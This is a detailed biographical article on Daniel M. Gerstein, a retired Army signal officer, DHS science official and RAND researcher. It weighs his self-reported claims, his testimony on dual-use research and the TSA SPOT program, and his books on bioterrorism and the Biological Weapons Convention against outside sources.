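# Daniel M. Gerstein: Army officer, Homeland Security science official and RAND researcher

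## Army service, the Pentagon and industry before 2011

Daniel M. Gerstein is a retired US Army colonel, a former science official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and a senior policy researcher at RAND, a nonprofit research organization. He graduated from West Point in 1980 and served in the Army's communications branch until about 2006. After three years at the defense contractor L-3 Communications, he joined the Pentagon in 2009 to work on policy toward weapons of mass destruction. He was deputy under secretary, and for a time acting under secretary, for science and technology at DHS from August 2011 to December 2014, and then moved to RAND. During his career he also earned a doctorate in biodefense, wrote books on national security and biological weapons, and began teaching at American University. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, lists him as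 its board secretary.

Gerstein's branch, the Signal Corps, builds and runs the Army's communications and networks. Its members trace it to 1860, when Major Albert J. Myer persuaded the Army to adopt a system of signaling with flags by day and torches by night, according to a piece from the branch's magazine on DVIDS, the military's media site. Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Biodefense partly overlaps with that subject, but it covers preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous outbreaks as well as biological attacks. As a civilian, Gerstein belonged to the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top tier of federal managers. Career officials fill most of its posts and political appointees fill some.

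Much of the record of Gerstein's early career comes from Gerstein himself. The fullest account is a 2017 CV on the website of the U.S. House of Representatives. Shorter biographies posted by various organizations share whole phrases with the CV, so their agreement with it is weak evidence. The Military Times awards database, which draws on West Point's register of graduates, provides a partial check. It links five decorations to particular posts and dates, but its editors mark four of the five entries as still needing a citation.

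### From West Point to the Gulf War

Gerstein graduated in 1980, according to Military Times and the title page of his 1992 thesis for the Army's staff college, *National Strategy, Future Threats and Defense Spending*. The CV gives no graduation year. The title page also lists a 1986 master's degree in operations research from Georgia Tech.

Operations research uses mathematical models to compare ways of using limited resources. It suits an army because questions such as whether it has enough ships for a war can't be tested by staging one. At Georgia Tech, Gerstein and Sean Searles wrote a two-volume study of validation and verification, which means checking that a large computer simulation works as its designers intended and resembles what it simulates. Gerstein was then an analyst at the Army Concepts Analysis Agency from 1986 to 1988, where he worked on studies of transportation, very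 fast sealift and conventional arms control. By his account, the agency chose him in 1987 as its outstanding analyst from a pool of 250.

Gerstein next worked on arms control. On the Army Staff from 1988 to 1990, he developed and analyzed negotiating positions for the talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact bargained over limits on tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear arms. In 1989 he published a book chapter on the minimum density of forces needed to defend Europe. The question mattered to the talks because a side that gave up too many units might not have enough left to hold its front.

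He was aide-de-camp to the Army's vice chief of staff, its second-ranking officer, in 1990 and 1991. Military Times lists a Legion of Merit for his service in that post. In 1991 he went to the Gulf War as assistant division signal officer of the 3rd Armored Division, and from 1992 to 1994 he held signal and battalion staff jobs with the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas.

### Bosnia

In 1994 Gerstein moved to the Joint Staff in Washington as special assistant and speechwriter to General Wesley Clark, its director for strategic plans and policy. He also traveled with Clark as executive officer, and so joined the small delegation that Richard Holbrooke, an assistant secretary of state, led in 1995 to try to end the war in Bosnia.

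Serb artillery had closed Sarajevo's airport that summer. The only way into the city that avoided Serb lines was a two-hour drive over Mount Igman, Holbrooke wrote in a memoir excerpted in FAMA Collection's *Igman Tragedy*. On August 19 the rain-soaked road crumbled under a French armored personnel carrier carrying part of the delegation. The crash killed Robert Frasure, the chief US negotiator for Bosnia; Joseph Kruzel, a deputy assistant secretary of defense; and Colonel Samuel Nelson Drew of the National Security Council staff. Gerstein, who was also in the vehicle, survived.

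He told the story twenty years later in a commentary for Fox News, republished as RAND's *20 Years Later, the Lessons of Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2015). He wrote that five of the eight passengers died, but a military news story, DVIDS's *Bosnian Marker Honors U.S. Envoys* (1997), lists four dead, the three envoys and one French soldier. Nobody seems to have suspected an attack for long. President Clinton told reporters that Holbrooke and Clark, whom he called virtual eyewitnesses, had seen no evidence of foul play, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995).

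Gerstein holds the Soldier's Medal, which the Army gives for heroism at the risk of life outside combat. The U.S. Army's *"For Heroism...." The Soldier's Medal* describes two cavalrymen who earned it by repeatedly lifting a Humvee just long enough for the man pinned beneath it to breathe. Military Times links Gerstein's medal to his Joint Staff post of 1994 to 1996 but doesn't describe the act. The most likely occasion is Mount Igman. He received the Defense Superior Service Medal for the same post. The evidence for his State Department Distinguished Service Award, which he dates to 1995, comes from his own biographies. Military Times doesn't list it, but all five of its entries are military decorations.

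It is also unclear how much he shaped the settlement. His biographies say that he served on the delegation "that negotiated the peace settlement." The delegation did negotiate it, but his job was staff aide to Clark. After a memorial service at Arlington, the surviving members met Clinton. Gerstein recalled that Clinton was determined to stop the fighting and bring the factions to a lasting agreement. The parties reached the Dayton Accords that November, and NATO troops went in to enforce them.

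Gerstein later wrote that the intervention ended the killing and kept the war from spreading, but left Bosnia divided along a 1,080-kilometer boundary that roughly follows the final front lines. He argued that outside troops can only set the conditions for peace. On this view, stopping a war is much easier than building institutions that would let people live in one country afterwards. He also argued that elections had deepened the division because the rules required candidates to define themselves by ethnicity and voters had rewarded nationalists.

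From 1996 to 1998 Gerstein commanded the 141st Signal Battalion, which supported US forces in Bosnia and Germany. It had about 650 people and an annual budget of more than $15 million. This is the best documented of his Army posts because a reporter visited. Nextgov's *Peacekeeping battalion crafts comm support* (1998), filed from the main US base at Tuzla, quotes him but misspells his name as "Lt. Col. Dan Gersten."

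The battalion linked 16 base camps, nine with the Army's own field equipment and seven with a mix of Army equipment and commercial systems that Sprint had installed. The soldiers improvised much of the work. One radio link ran 68 kilometers on equipment designed for 30. To connect a helicopter base near Tuzla, the soldiers bought wireless networking gear from a catalog for $7,000 and put the transmitter on an old Yugoslav air force tower. They also replaced aging office computers with more than 200 new PCs.

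Some of the battalion's work had little to do with US troops. In 1997, after Serbs removed equipment from the microwave system linking Bosnia's radio and television networks, the battalion borrowed parts and repaired it so that the public would hear more than one side. During that year's elections, the battalion gave the base camps receivers tuned to the international monitors' radio network so that troops could respond quickly to a call for help.

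### Did he lead the Army's transformation?

Gerstein returned to the Army Staff in 1999, first as a team chief in the office that matches programs to budgets. From 2000 to 2001 he directed the Army Transformation Office. His biographies at Federal News Network and the firm Ridge-Lane say that in this post he "led the Army's most comprehensive restructuring since World War II," and his Federation of American Scientists biography uses nearly the same words.

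General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, announced the restructuring in October 1999. He thought the Army's light infantry could deploy fast but lacked firepower and protection, while its tank units had both but took too long to arrive. He wanted the Army to be able to land a combat-ready brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. Planners meant to keep and upgrade part of the existing heavy force, form six to eight interim brigades on lighter wheeled vehicles, and from 2008 begin replacing everything with a new "Objective Force." The program would take about 30 years. According to Nextgov's *Transformation defined* (2000), it depended on information technology at every level, from satellites to receivers inside munitions. That may be why a signal officer got the job.

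For GAO's *Military Transformation* (2001), Congress's auditors examined who was in charge of the Army's transformation. They did their fieldwork from November 2000 to August 2001, roughly when Gerstein ran the Transformation Office. They found the work split into 14 "lines of operation," such as doctrine, training, logistics and installations, each with a responsible organization and a civilian overseer. The deputy chief of staff for operations had five lines, the Training and Doctrine Command had three, and other commands and staff offices had the rest, but the Transformation Office had none. Generals representing the 14 lines met every two weeks with the vice chief of staff to settle decisions, and Shinseki received regular briefings.

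Gerstein describes his work more specifically and modestly in his CV than the biographies do. He calls himself the chief of staff's "lead change agent" and says he explained the transformation to senior defense leaders, Congress and industry in more than 50 briefings, and evaluated technologies for the force. An office of that kind informs and coordinates. By 2004 the office was under the deputy chief of staff for operations, and it produced the U.S. Army's *2004 Army Transformation Roadmap* (2004).

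The dates also count against the stronger claim. Shinseki announced the change before Gerstein took the job, and Gerstein held it for less than two years of a 30-year plan. Vehicle delays had pushed the first interim brigade's readiness date from December 2001 to as late as May 2003, so Gerstein left before any transformed brigade was ready. As Shinseki's term was ending, Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation said he had "built the foundation for transformation" and that a successor would have to make the vision real, according to Nextgov's *Army vacuum could affect transformation* (2003).

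Shinseki ordered the Army's transformation, and the vice chief and about a dozen generals ran it. Gerstein directed the office that promoted and helped coordinate it, so "led" is too strong a word for his role. Military Times lists a second Legion of Merit for that work.

### The 93rd Signal Brigade and the end of the analog army

His last command was the 93rd Signal Brigade at Fort Gordon, Georgia, from 2001 to 2003. The brigade had about 1,600 people and a yearly budget of over $30 million. It supported US forces under Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, and Northern Command, which covers the United States and its neighbors. He says he set up Southern Command's first cybersecurity center after the September 11 attacks. He also says that he began an effort to improve communications across the borders between Colombia and its Andean neighbors, and that the Colombian government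 gave him an award. He doesn't date the Andean work, but he probably did it during this command, since the brigade served Southern Command. Military Times lists a third Legion of Merit for this command.

In February 2003, a month before the Iraq War began, Gerstein described to a reporter how military communications had changed in the twelve years since the Gulf War, in Federal Computer Week's *Soldier has seen analog wars turn digital*.

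In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders ran the war by voice. The 3rd Armored Division had only one satellite system that could carry data, and it stayed with the main command post. By 2003, Gerstein said, senior commanders cared more about their data networks than their voice networks, though soldiers in close combat still relied on simple radios.

Video became available to lower levels of command in the same years. In the Gulf War, it was scarce and limited to high levels. In Bosnia, live pictures from surveillance systems reached division headquarters. By 2003, brigades and some battalions held video conferences in the field, and drones had spread across the battlefield.

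In 1991 the Army had a limited number of Global Positioning System (GPS) receivers, and they weren't connected to each other, so a receiver showed a unit only its own position. Once networks linked the receivers, an infantry division could see its own units on a shared map in real time and had a better chance of telling friend from foe.

Gerstein called the Gulf War "an analog conflict" and expected the new systems to make the balance against Iraq even more one-sided. He added that digital equipment was unevenly spread, and in the 2003 war large parts of the Army still lacked the shared map he had described. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, demand for satellite tracking of friendly forces rose after US troops fired on their own side in the region. The chief of staff then ordered the capability for the entire Army, and about 55,000 sets eventually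 came into use.

### Fellowship, industry and the Pentagon's WMD office

After Fort Gordon he returned to staff work in Washington. By his account, he co-led the transition team for a new secretary of the Army in 2004 and 2005. He spent part of the same period in New York as a military fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organization and research center. In his CV he says that he "served on" its task force on North America. *Building a North American Community*, the task force's report, lists him as one of four observers. Unlike members, observers did not endorse the report's proposals, which included a common external tariff and a shared security perimeter by 2010. He is also thanked in the acknowledgments for helping the task force's sessions run well. He finished his Army career as executive officer to the under secretary of the Army in 2005 and 2006.

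L-3 Communications then hired him as vice president for homeland security services. He ran a business unit with its own profit and loss, which sold American and foreign customers port and maritime security, emergency exercises, WMD preparedness, and protection for critical infrastructure (essential systems such as power and water). While at the company, he completed his doctorate and joined the leadership of the Project on National Security Reform, a group that aimed to draft a new national security act.

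In 2009 he became principal director for countering WMD in the policy arm of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Ridge-Lane biography describes him as a political appointee there. The job involved advising the secretary and managing the policy office's positions on several international agreements. These included the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which ban those weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among governments to restrict exports of missiles and related technology that could deliver them. The job also covered the Law of the Sea convention, which sets rules for navigation and maritime rights.

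The rest of the portfolio was more hands-on, covering cooperative threat reduction and counterproliferation. Through cooperative threat reduction, the United States pays for and helps with securing or destroying dangerous weapons and materials in other countries. The program began with the arsenal of the collapsing Soviet Union. Counterproliferation covers efforts to stop the spread of such weapons and to defend against them. In 2010 and 2011 Gerstein also led an initiative to develop a biosurveillance system for the Defense Department, which would gather and interpret early signs of disease or biological attack. His biographies differ on how far the work got. The Federal News Network version describes an initiative to develop the system, while the Federation of American Scientists version credits him with developing it. He left for DHS in August 2011.

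## Running science and technology at Homeland Security, 2011–2014

Gerstein came to DHS as deputy to Tara O'Toole, the under secretary for science and technology. Congress created the Science and Technology Directorate in the 2002 law that established the department, to give DHS its own scientific advice and research (Shea, 2013, *The DHS S&T Directorate*). The directorate serves the department's operating agencies, such as the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), as well as firefighters and other first responders. It manages projects from development until the users take them over (Department of Homeland Security, *About the Science and Technology Directorate*).

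O'Toole listed recent results for Congress in *Testimony of the Honorable Tara O'Toole, M.D., MPH* (2012). They included a rescue tool that cut the time needed to break through reinforced concrete by 85 percent, a handheld radio that works on several emergency services' frequencies, and a vaccine against one strain of foot-and-mouth disease. The directorate also gave advice, for example showing the border agency how to use its aircraft much more effectively against smugglers' small planes at no extra cost.

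The under secretary runs the directorate and is science adviser to the secretary and deputy secretary, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. The president nominates the under secretary, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The deputy helps run the directorate and can serve as acting under secretary when there is no confirmed one.

### Dates, titles and responsibilities

Gerstein was acting under secretary for about six and a half of his roughly 40 months at DHS. O'Toole still held the post on July 17, 2013, when she testified before a Senate committee (*Testimony of the Honorable Tara O'Toole, M.D., MPH*, 2013). Her last day was September 23, and Federal News Network reported that Gerstein would take over on an interim basis. The Senate confirmed Reginald Brothers as the new under secretary on April 7, 2014, according to the Congressional Record (*Vote on Brothers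 Nomination*, 2014). Gerstein's time as acting head would have been slightly longer if Brothers didn't start at once. The CV on the U.S. House of Representatives website lists both of Gerstein's jobs in one entry dated 2011 to 2014, with the acting title first, so a reader could easily think he ran the directorate for longer.

He has also said that he was a political appointee. In a talk described in George Mason University's *Book Talk*, he said the Obama administration brought him in because of his book on bioterrorism. That remark fits his arrival at the Pentagon in 2009. He was probably a political appointee at DHS too, but the evidence is thin. His CV mentions only the Senior Executive Service, which doesn't establish whether his appointment was political.

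By his account, he managed five internal laboratories and a university program with nine Centers of Excellence, which reached more than 200 colleges and universities in the United States and abroad. He supervised research on border and maritime security, chemical and biological defense, cybersecurity, explosives, first responder technology and resilient systems. The laboratories included the Plum Island Animal Disease Center in New York and a national center for analyzing biological threats, so his doctorate in biodefense was directly useful.

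### How large was the budget?

Gerstein managed a budget of over $1.1 billion, according to his CV. DHS budget figures show that the directorate had that much only near the end of his time there, in fiscal 2014, which began in October 2013, a week after he became acting head.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Laboratory facilities | Research, development and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 828 | 140 | 460 |
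| 2012 | 668 | 177 | 266 |
| 2013 | 794 | 158 | 425 |
| 2014 | 1,220 | 548 | 462 |
| 2015 | 1,104 | 435 | 457 |

O'Toole's 2012 testimony supports the research figure for 2012. She asked for $478 million in research money for 2013 and called it an increase of $212.3 million, which implies about $266 million in 2012. The George Mason article says Gerstein managed a $1.5 billion budget "at one point," but no year's budget comes close to that.

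Most of the growth was in spending on buildings. The total rose by $426 million between 2013 and 2014, and $390 million of that was for laboratory facilities. Research funding in 2014 was almost the same as in 2011.

Most of the facilities money was probably for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, which DHS planned as the replacement for Plum Island. O'Toole had made the case for it in 2012. Plum Island's laboratory dated from 1954 and lacked the highest level of biological containment, so its scientists couldn't study livestock infected with the most dangerous diseases that pass between animals and people. A large outbreak could be very expensive even if it harmed no humans. Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic cost an estimated $11 billion and led to the killing of more than six million animals.

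DHS had expected to pay for the new laboratory by selling Plum Island. By 2012 O'Toole no longer thought a sale would raise enough, and the estimated construction cost had risen by more than 30 percent. Congress had provided $50 million of the $150 million that the administration requested for that year. DHS was arranging for outside experts to review whether to build the laboratory as planned, shrink it, or keep Plum Island and rely on foreign laboratories for the most dangerous work. Even on a fast schedule, construction would take five years and accreditation two more, so the laboratory would not open while Gerstein was at DHS.

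Congress cut the directorate's research and development budget by 43 percent for fiscal 2012, his first full year there. The cut ended more than 100 projects. O'Toole warned that paying for buildings with research money means abandoning work before it has produced anything. Research funding recovered most of the loss in 2013 but stayed below her request.

### Laboratories and dual-use research

Gerstein testified to Congress twice in April 2012. Judging by its title in his CV, the House hearing on April 19 was about finding efficiencies in homeland security research at DHS and Department of Energy laboratories. DHS had reason to consider both sets of laboratories together, because it ran its own and also sponsored work at Energy Department laboratories such as Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

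The Senate hearing later that month was about dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm to people, agriculture, the environment or national security. The subject was in the news because two research teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Opponents of publishing the findings feared that someone could use them to cause a pandemic, while supporters thought they would help countries watch for one. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals leave out key details. It reversed its recommendation in March 2012, after seeing revised papers.

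In his prepared remarks, Gerstein mostly explained how DHS reviewed its own research, according to the transcript of his *Testimony* on the news site FedScoop. He didn't mention H5N1. He knew the review system well because the office at its center reported directly to him as deputy under secretary.

A program manager proposing a project first went through a checklist of rules that might apply. The compliance office then sorted biological and chemical projects into three tiers. It considered whether a project used especially dangerous agents, included one of seven kinds of experiment the advisory board had singled out, could expose a national weakness, or might look like a breach of an arms control treaty. Projects it flagged went to a group chaired by the deputy secretary of DHS. Experiments of concern could not begin without approval from the department's leaders, and researchers had to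 seek approval again before changing an approved project.

DHS also controlled the release of research results. Its contracts usually let it object to publication, and a separate panel considered whether to keep results secret. Grants gave DHS less power, so it added terms requiring researchers to report any sensitive discovery immediately. It used contracts for research that needed closer supervision.

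The main strength of this system was that DHS asked its questions before work started, when changing or stopping a project was much easier. The H5N1 dispute, by contrast, broke out after the experiments were finished, when the remaining choices were to publish the results, censor them or try to keep them secret. A government-wide policy issued on March 29, 2012, also required agencies to consider in advance the risks of research they funded.

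But the system covered only a small part of biology. The Department of Health and Human Services paid for most US life-science research, and Gerstein acknowledged that much of the work of concern was privately funded or took place abroad. He also said that almost all bioscience had some dual-use application, so a strict rule against such work would stop much useful research. He therefore called for shared responsibility, with better national laws and scientists who took the risk seriously when planning their work.

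That was a reasonable aim, but he offered few ways to achieve it. A scientist outside DHS's control who disagreed about the danger could go ahead anyway, and Gerstein said that the department's procedures would not necessarily suit other institutions. His praise for open publication as the way science works best was also in some tension with his description of a department that kept the right to prevent it. DHS could accept this because its research served a security mission, but a university would find it much harder.

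### The dispute over behavior detection

Gerstein's most contested testimony came on November 14, 2013, two weeks after a gunman killed a TSA officer at Los Angeles International Airport. A House subcommittee was examining Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a TSA program that tried to identify dangerous passengers by their behavior. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Hudson, began by rebuking Gerstein for not submitting a written statement in time, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *TSA's SPOT Program and Initial Lessons from the LAX Shooting* (2014). Gerstein apologized, and a statement appears in the printed record.

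SPOT officers worked in pairs, watching people in the checkpoint line and talking briefly with some of them. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points got extra screening, and one who then reached a higher total was referred to the police. By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the program since 2007.

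TSA had expanded SPOT nationwide before anyone had shown that it worked. The Science and Technology Directorate hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit, to test it. AIR's study came out in April 2011, four months before Gerstein joined DHS, so he was defending work he had inherited.

From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports gave extra screening to 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by SPOT. The study counted a passenger as high-risk if officers found fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if police arrested the passenger. SPOT was 4 to 52 times as successful as random selection, depending on the measure, and the directorate's main figure was nine times.

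GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), released the day before the hearing, rejected this evidence. It found that the officers hadn't treated the two groups alike. They knew how each passenger had been chosen, and might have looked less closely at those chosen at random because they expected to find nothing.

The scoring system made the arrest figures especially unreliable. Passengers chosen through SPOT began extra screening with enough points to have triggered it, while randomly chosen passengers began with few or none. Both groups needed the same higher total before officers called the police, so SPOT passengers needed fewer additional points. Every randomly chosen passenger whom the police arrested had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, but most SPOT arrests were for other reasons, such as an outstanding warrant, public drunkenness or suspected illegal entry.

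The random sample had problems too. At one airport, officers picked passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. AIR had proposed using 143 airports, but TSA used only 43, where local officials had decided to take part. Random cases came in so slowly that TSA added 18 airports after more than seven months. As a result, 61 percent of the random screenings took place between July and September 2010, compared with 33 percent of the SPOT screenings. Travelers differ from season to season, which could account for some of the difference in results between the two groups.

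GAO also doubted the idea behind the program. It looked at reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection and found that people who rely on behavior are right about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. SPOT officers also didn't seem to apply the signs consistently. They made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers GAO studied made none in two years.

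Gerstein made three main arguments for SPOT. He said the study's errors were probably small because it had a large sample and several measures of success. He said Australia, Israel and other countries used similar methods, and that many of SPOT's signs also appeared in Defense Department research on suicide bombers. He also asked Congress to judge SPOT by what it added to a system that included X-ray machines, dogs and air marshals.

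The first argument is weak because a large sample reduces errors due to chance, but not bias. If officers search one group harder than the other, adding more passengers only measures the same distortion more precisely.

Foreign comparisons didn't help much either. Stephen Lord, who presented GAO's findings, pointed out that Israel interviews every passenger and allows racial profiling, and Gerstein agreed that its methods wouldn't suit the much larger American system. Lord also described a study from an unnamed country that first found some merit in behavioral signs but concluded in its second phase that they were a poor use of resources.

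Gerstein's point about layers was better. A screening method that misses most threats can still be worth having if it catches some people whom the other methods would miss. But TSA hadn't measured how much SPOT added, and according to its own plan, it would need at least three more years before it could begin reporting on the program's effectiveness.

He was more careful in his written statement, where he agreed that DHS needed more research to validate the scoring sheet fully, than in his answers. When Representative Bennie Thompson asked whether he stood by the study, he said "indeed," and he told the committee that nine times better "means 900 percent better." The increase would be 800 percent. More importantly, the figure doesn't measure how often SPOT found anything. At 49 airports over two years, about 61,000 referrals led to 365 arrests, according to *Aviation Security* (Lord, 2013).

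TSA's administrator, John Pistole, knew of no terrorist plot revealed by those arrests, but he argued that the officers deterred attackers. That may be true, but the study couldn't show it, because it measured success mostly by whether officers found ordinary offenders. Someone carrying drugs may behave quite differently from someone planning to blow up a plane.

GAO had the better case. It showed that the ninefold figure couldn't support a program costing about $200 million a year, though it didn't prove that SPOT was useless. According to GAO's record of its earlier recommendations, DHS had described the study as a first step that wasn't designed to validate the method fully. Gerstein could have argued for further testing on that basis without defending the ninefold figure.

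DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit funding. The next year, Pistole (2014) still cited the directorate's study in a letter to a member of Congress. GAO later checked the 178 sources TSA gave for a revised list of 36 signs and found valid evidence for only eight, according to The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*. TSA eventually reduced the number of officers.

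### Handing over to Brothers

According to his CV, Gerstein "championed" two planning methods at DHS, operational analysis and technology roadmaps. Operational analysis means studying how an agency works to find where a change would help most. A roadmap sets out which technologies to develop and when. Both methods could help a research office avoid building things nobody uses.

In September 2014, after taking over the directorate, Brothers told two House subcommittees that he would set up a formal process for finding out what DHS's agencies needed and use the results to guide the directorate's roadmaps and new projects (*Testimony of the Honorable Reginald Brothers*, 2014). He also planned to send researchers to work alongside front-line staff, run fewer but larger programs, and finish a strategic plan by the end of the year. Gerstein may well have pushed for this kind of planning, but it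 evidently wasn't yet routine.

Gerstein's CV also lists him as senior counselor to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, in 2014. It doesn't describe the work or give the month he started. He left DHS for RAND in December 2014.

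## Doctorate, teaching and books

Gerstein earned his doctorate in biodefense from George Mason University in Virginia in 2008, while he was working in industry. He turned his dissertation, *Examining the Potential for a Bioterror Attack*, into the book *Bioterror in the 21st Century*, and he credits the book with bringing him into the Obama administration. His CV on the U.S. House of Representatives website dates the book to October 2009, and he joined the Pentagon that year, so the officials who hired him may have known the dissertation or a manuscript instead.

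He also values the degree for teaching him to work between scientists and officials. He told an audience at George Mason University that somebody has to understand both what happens in a laboratory and how policymakers think, and be able to warn either side that an idea probably won't work. He came to see that as his own role in government.

American University in Washington hired him as an adjunct professor in 2009, and he kept the job through his years in government. While at DHS he taught graduate courses on biological warfare and the evolution of military thought, according to Federal News Network. A later biography, HSToday's *Daniel Gerstein*, adds technology policy and global health security to his subjects. The latest course on his faculty page, American University's *Dan Gerstein*, is a spring 2025 class on technology and national security, though he may still teach.

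His first two books, *Securing America's Future* (2005) and *Leading at the Speed of Light* (2006), are about national strategy in the information age, a natural subject for a signal officer. His third, *Assignment: Pentagon* (2007), written with Perry M. Smith, is a guide to succeeding in the Pentagon's bureaucracy. None of the three has much to do with biology, and the earliest work on disease listed in his CV is a 2007 report on pandemic planning.

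### Using game theory to study bioterrorism

*Bioterror in the 21st Century* centers on three developments that Gerstein thought were making biological attacks more likely. Globalization let infections travel quickly and put dangerous information online, terrorists were killing more people per major attack, and biotechnology was advancing faster than governments could control it. He also warned that every new laboratory for studying dangerous organisms adds to the chance of an accident or theft. In one of his scenarios, terrorists pose as researchers to trick biologists into helping them.

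Two independent reviewers describe *Bioterror in the 21st Century*: Laurence in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and Anderson (2010) in the *Washington Times*. The book's most distinctive feature is its use of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

The method starts with a payoff matrix, a table with the terrorists' options along one side and the defenders' along the other. Each cell shows how well both sides would do with that pair of choices. Gerstein then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing only its own. This stability makes an equilibrium useful as a forecast. Laurence compares this to the way military planners try to identify an enemy's most likely course of action before deciding how to respond.

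Gerstein did this for three kinds of terrorist group, which he called traditional, waning and apocalyptic. He found a likely equilibrium for traditional groups and suggested dividing defensive resources according to it. He mostly set waning groups aside because they were already in decline. He found no equilibrium for apocalyptic groups, so he had little to recommend.

A game can lack an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose a government can guard only one of two cities, and a group can attack only one. If the government guards the first city, the group will prefer to attack the second. The government will then want to guard the second, and the group will want to switch back to the first, so neither side ever settles on a city.

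But the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. In the example, if the cities matter equally, each side should toss a coin. So Gerstein's finding can only mean that apocalyptic groups have no equilibrium in fixed choices. He could have gone on to give the advice that naturally follows, which is to vary the defenses so that attackers can't plan around them. This gap is serious because apocalyptic groups are probably the most willing to cause deaths on a huge scale.

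The numbers in the tables are also a problem, because an analyst has to estimate how much a secretive group wants each outcome, and a different estimate can produce a different equilibrium. Anderson, a retired Marine officer, objected that game theory leads its users to put numbers on existing tools when they should be thinking creatively, and preferred to add war games in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Anderson taught a course in red teaming and so had a stake in the method, but the objection is fair because a payoff matrix can include only the options its author has already thought of.

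Gerstein concluded that the United States had the least influence over terrorists' capabilities, because globalization was spreading the necessary knowledge and equipment. It might have more influence over their motives and intentions. He thought the best defense, along with physical protection, might be to convince potential attackers that using biological weapons wasn't in their interest. This could work on a group with political goals and supporters to lose, but is much less promising against people who want to end the world.

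Laurence thought the game theory would help policymakers but found the conclusions broad and some of the science already out of date. Anderson called the recommendations common sense and said most had appeared in other reports. Gerstein accepted, as Anderson noted, that an effective biological attack would be extremely difficult, but he put much less weight on that difficulty a few years later.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

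Gerstein's next book was about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main treaty against these weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war but not their development. The BWC, in force since 1975, was the first arms control treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities not justified by protective or other peaceful purposes.

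The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not build up a supply for a weapon. Because the treaty doesn't rely on a fixed list of organisms, it also covers ones that scientists haven't made yet. But the same equipment can serve a vaccine program or a weapons program, so inspectors would often have to judge what its owners intended.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. Members are supposed to report on their biological activities each year, but many don't.

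Gerstein published *National Security and Arms Control in the Age of Biotechnology* in May 2013, while he was deputy under secretary at DHS. Its centerpiece is ten reasons why the BWC matters, according to Pandora Report's *GMU Alum Dr. Daniel Gerstein's New Book* (2013), an announcement from his old department. A German bookseller's description of the book quotes him calling the BWC "the most important arms control treaty of the 21st Century." One chapter considers whether to verify compliance with the treaty, and an appendix covers the principles of verification.

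He called for U.S. leadership in a commentary for U.S. News & World Report, which RAND republished as *The U.S. Needs to Exercise Leadership at the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015). The treaty's members meet every five years to review it. Gerstein had spoken about DHS's role at the 2011 conference in Geneva, and he called its outcome disappointing. The members couldn't even agree to enlarge the treaty's three-person support staff, and only a little over a third had passed the national laws the treaty calls for.

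He urged the Obama administration to set clear goals for the next conference, in 2016, and to build coalitions behind them, but he didn't say what the goals should be. He called verification a "vexing" issue and noted that a growing majority of members, including close American allies, wanted it, while the United States strongly opposed it. He didn't take a side, which weakens his call for American leadership, because other governments would have wanted to know whether Washington was willing to change its position.

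The American position on verification shifted in 2025, when President Trump called for a system that would use AI to verify compliance with the treaty. Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University who studies biological threats, wrote for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research group, that AI could search scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of illicit work. She added that it would be much less useful for judging a government's intentions or its scientists' practical skill.

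### Does biotechnology put weapons in more hands?

Gerstein also made his strongest claim about the danger in the 2015 commentary, writing that the "democratization of biotechnology" had left the world "literally one rogue microbiologist away from a potentially devastating biological attack." He pointed to falling equipment costs, new tools for editing and synthesizing genes, and the first synthetic cell. Procedures that might have won a Nobel Prize a decade earlier were now routine in laboratories and even some secondary schools. He thought biotechnology was turning from an art into an industrial process, so governments were no longer the only ones who could wage biological warfare.

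He developed the argument in three articles for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about threats to humanity. The first, *How genetic editing became a national security threat*, appeared in April 2016. It was about gene editing, especially CRISPR, a technique that uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a chosen place in an organism's DNA, which the enzyme then cuts. In its summary of the article, the magazine warned of dangers "from accidental releases to biological attacks." In July Gerstein asked whether the BWC could survive CRISPR. In February 2017 he wrote about what he called glaring gaps in American biodefense, the country's preparations in case both the treaty and deterrence failed.

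Experts had disagreed about this for years. In 2009 Tara O'Toole, later Gerstein's superior at DHS, and Thomas Inglesby argued that no technical barriers would stop a group, or even an individual, from carrying out a catastrophic biological attack. Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester called that kind of argument fearmongering and said any large-scale threat would come from nations. Epstein, whose work they had criticized, replied in a review of their book that their advice would leave the country at greater risk if they were wrong.

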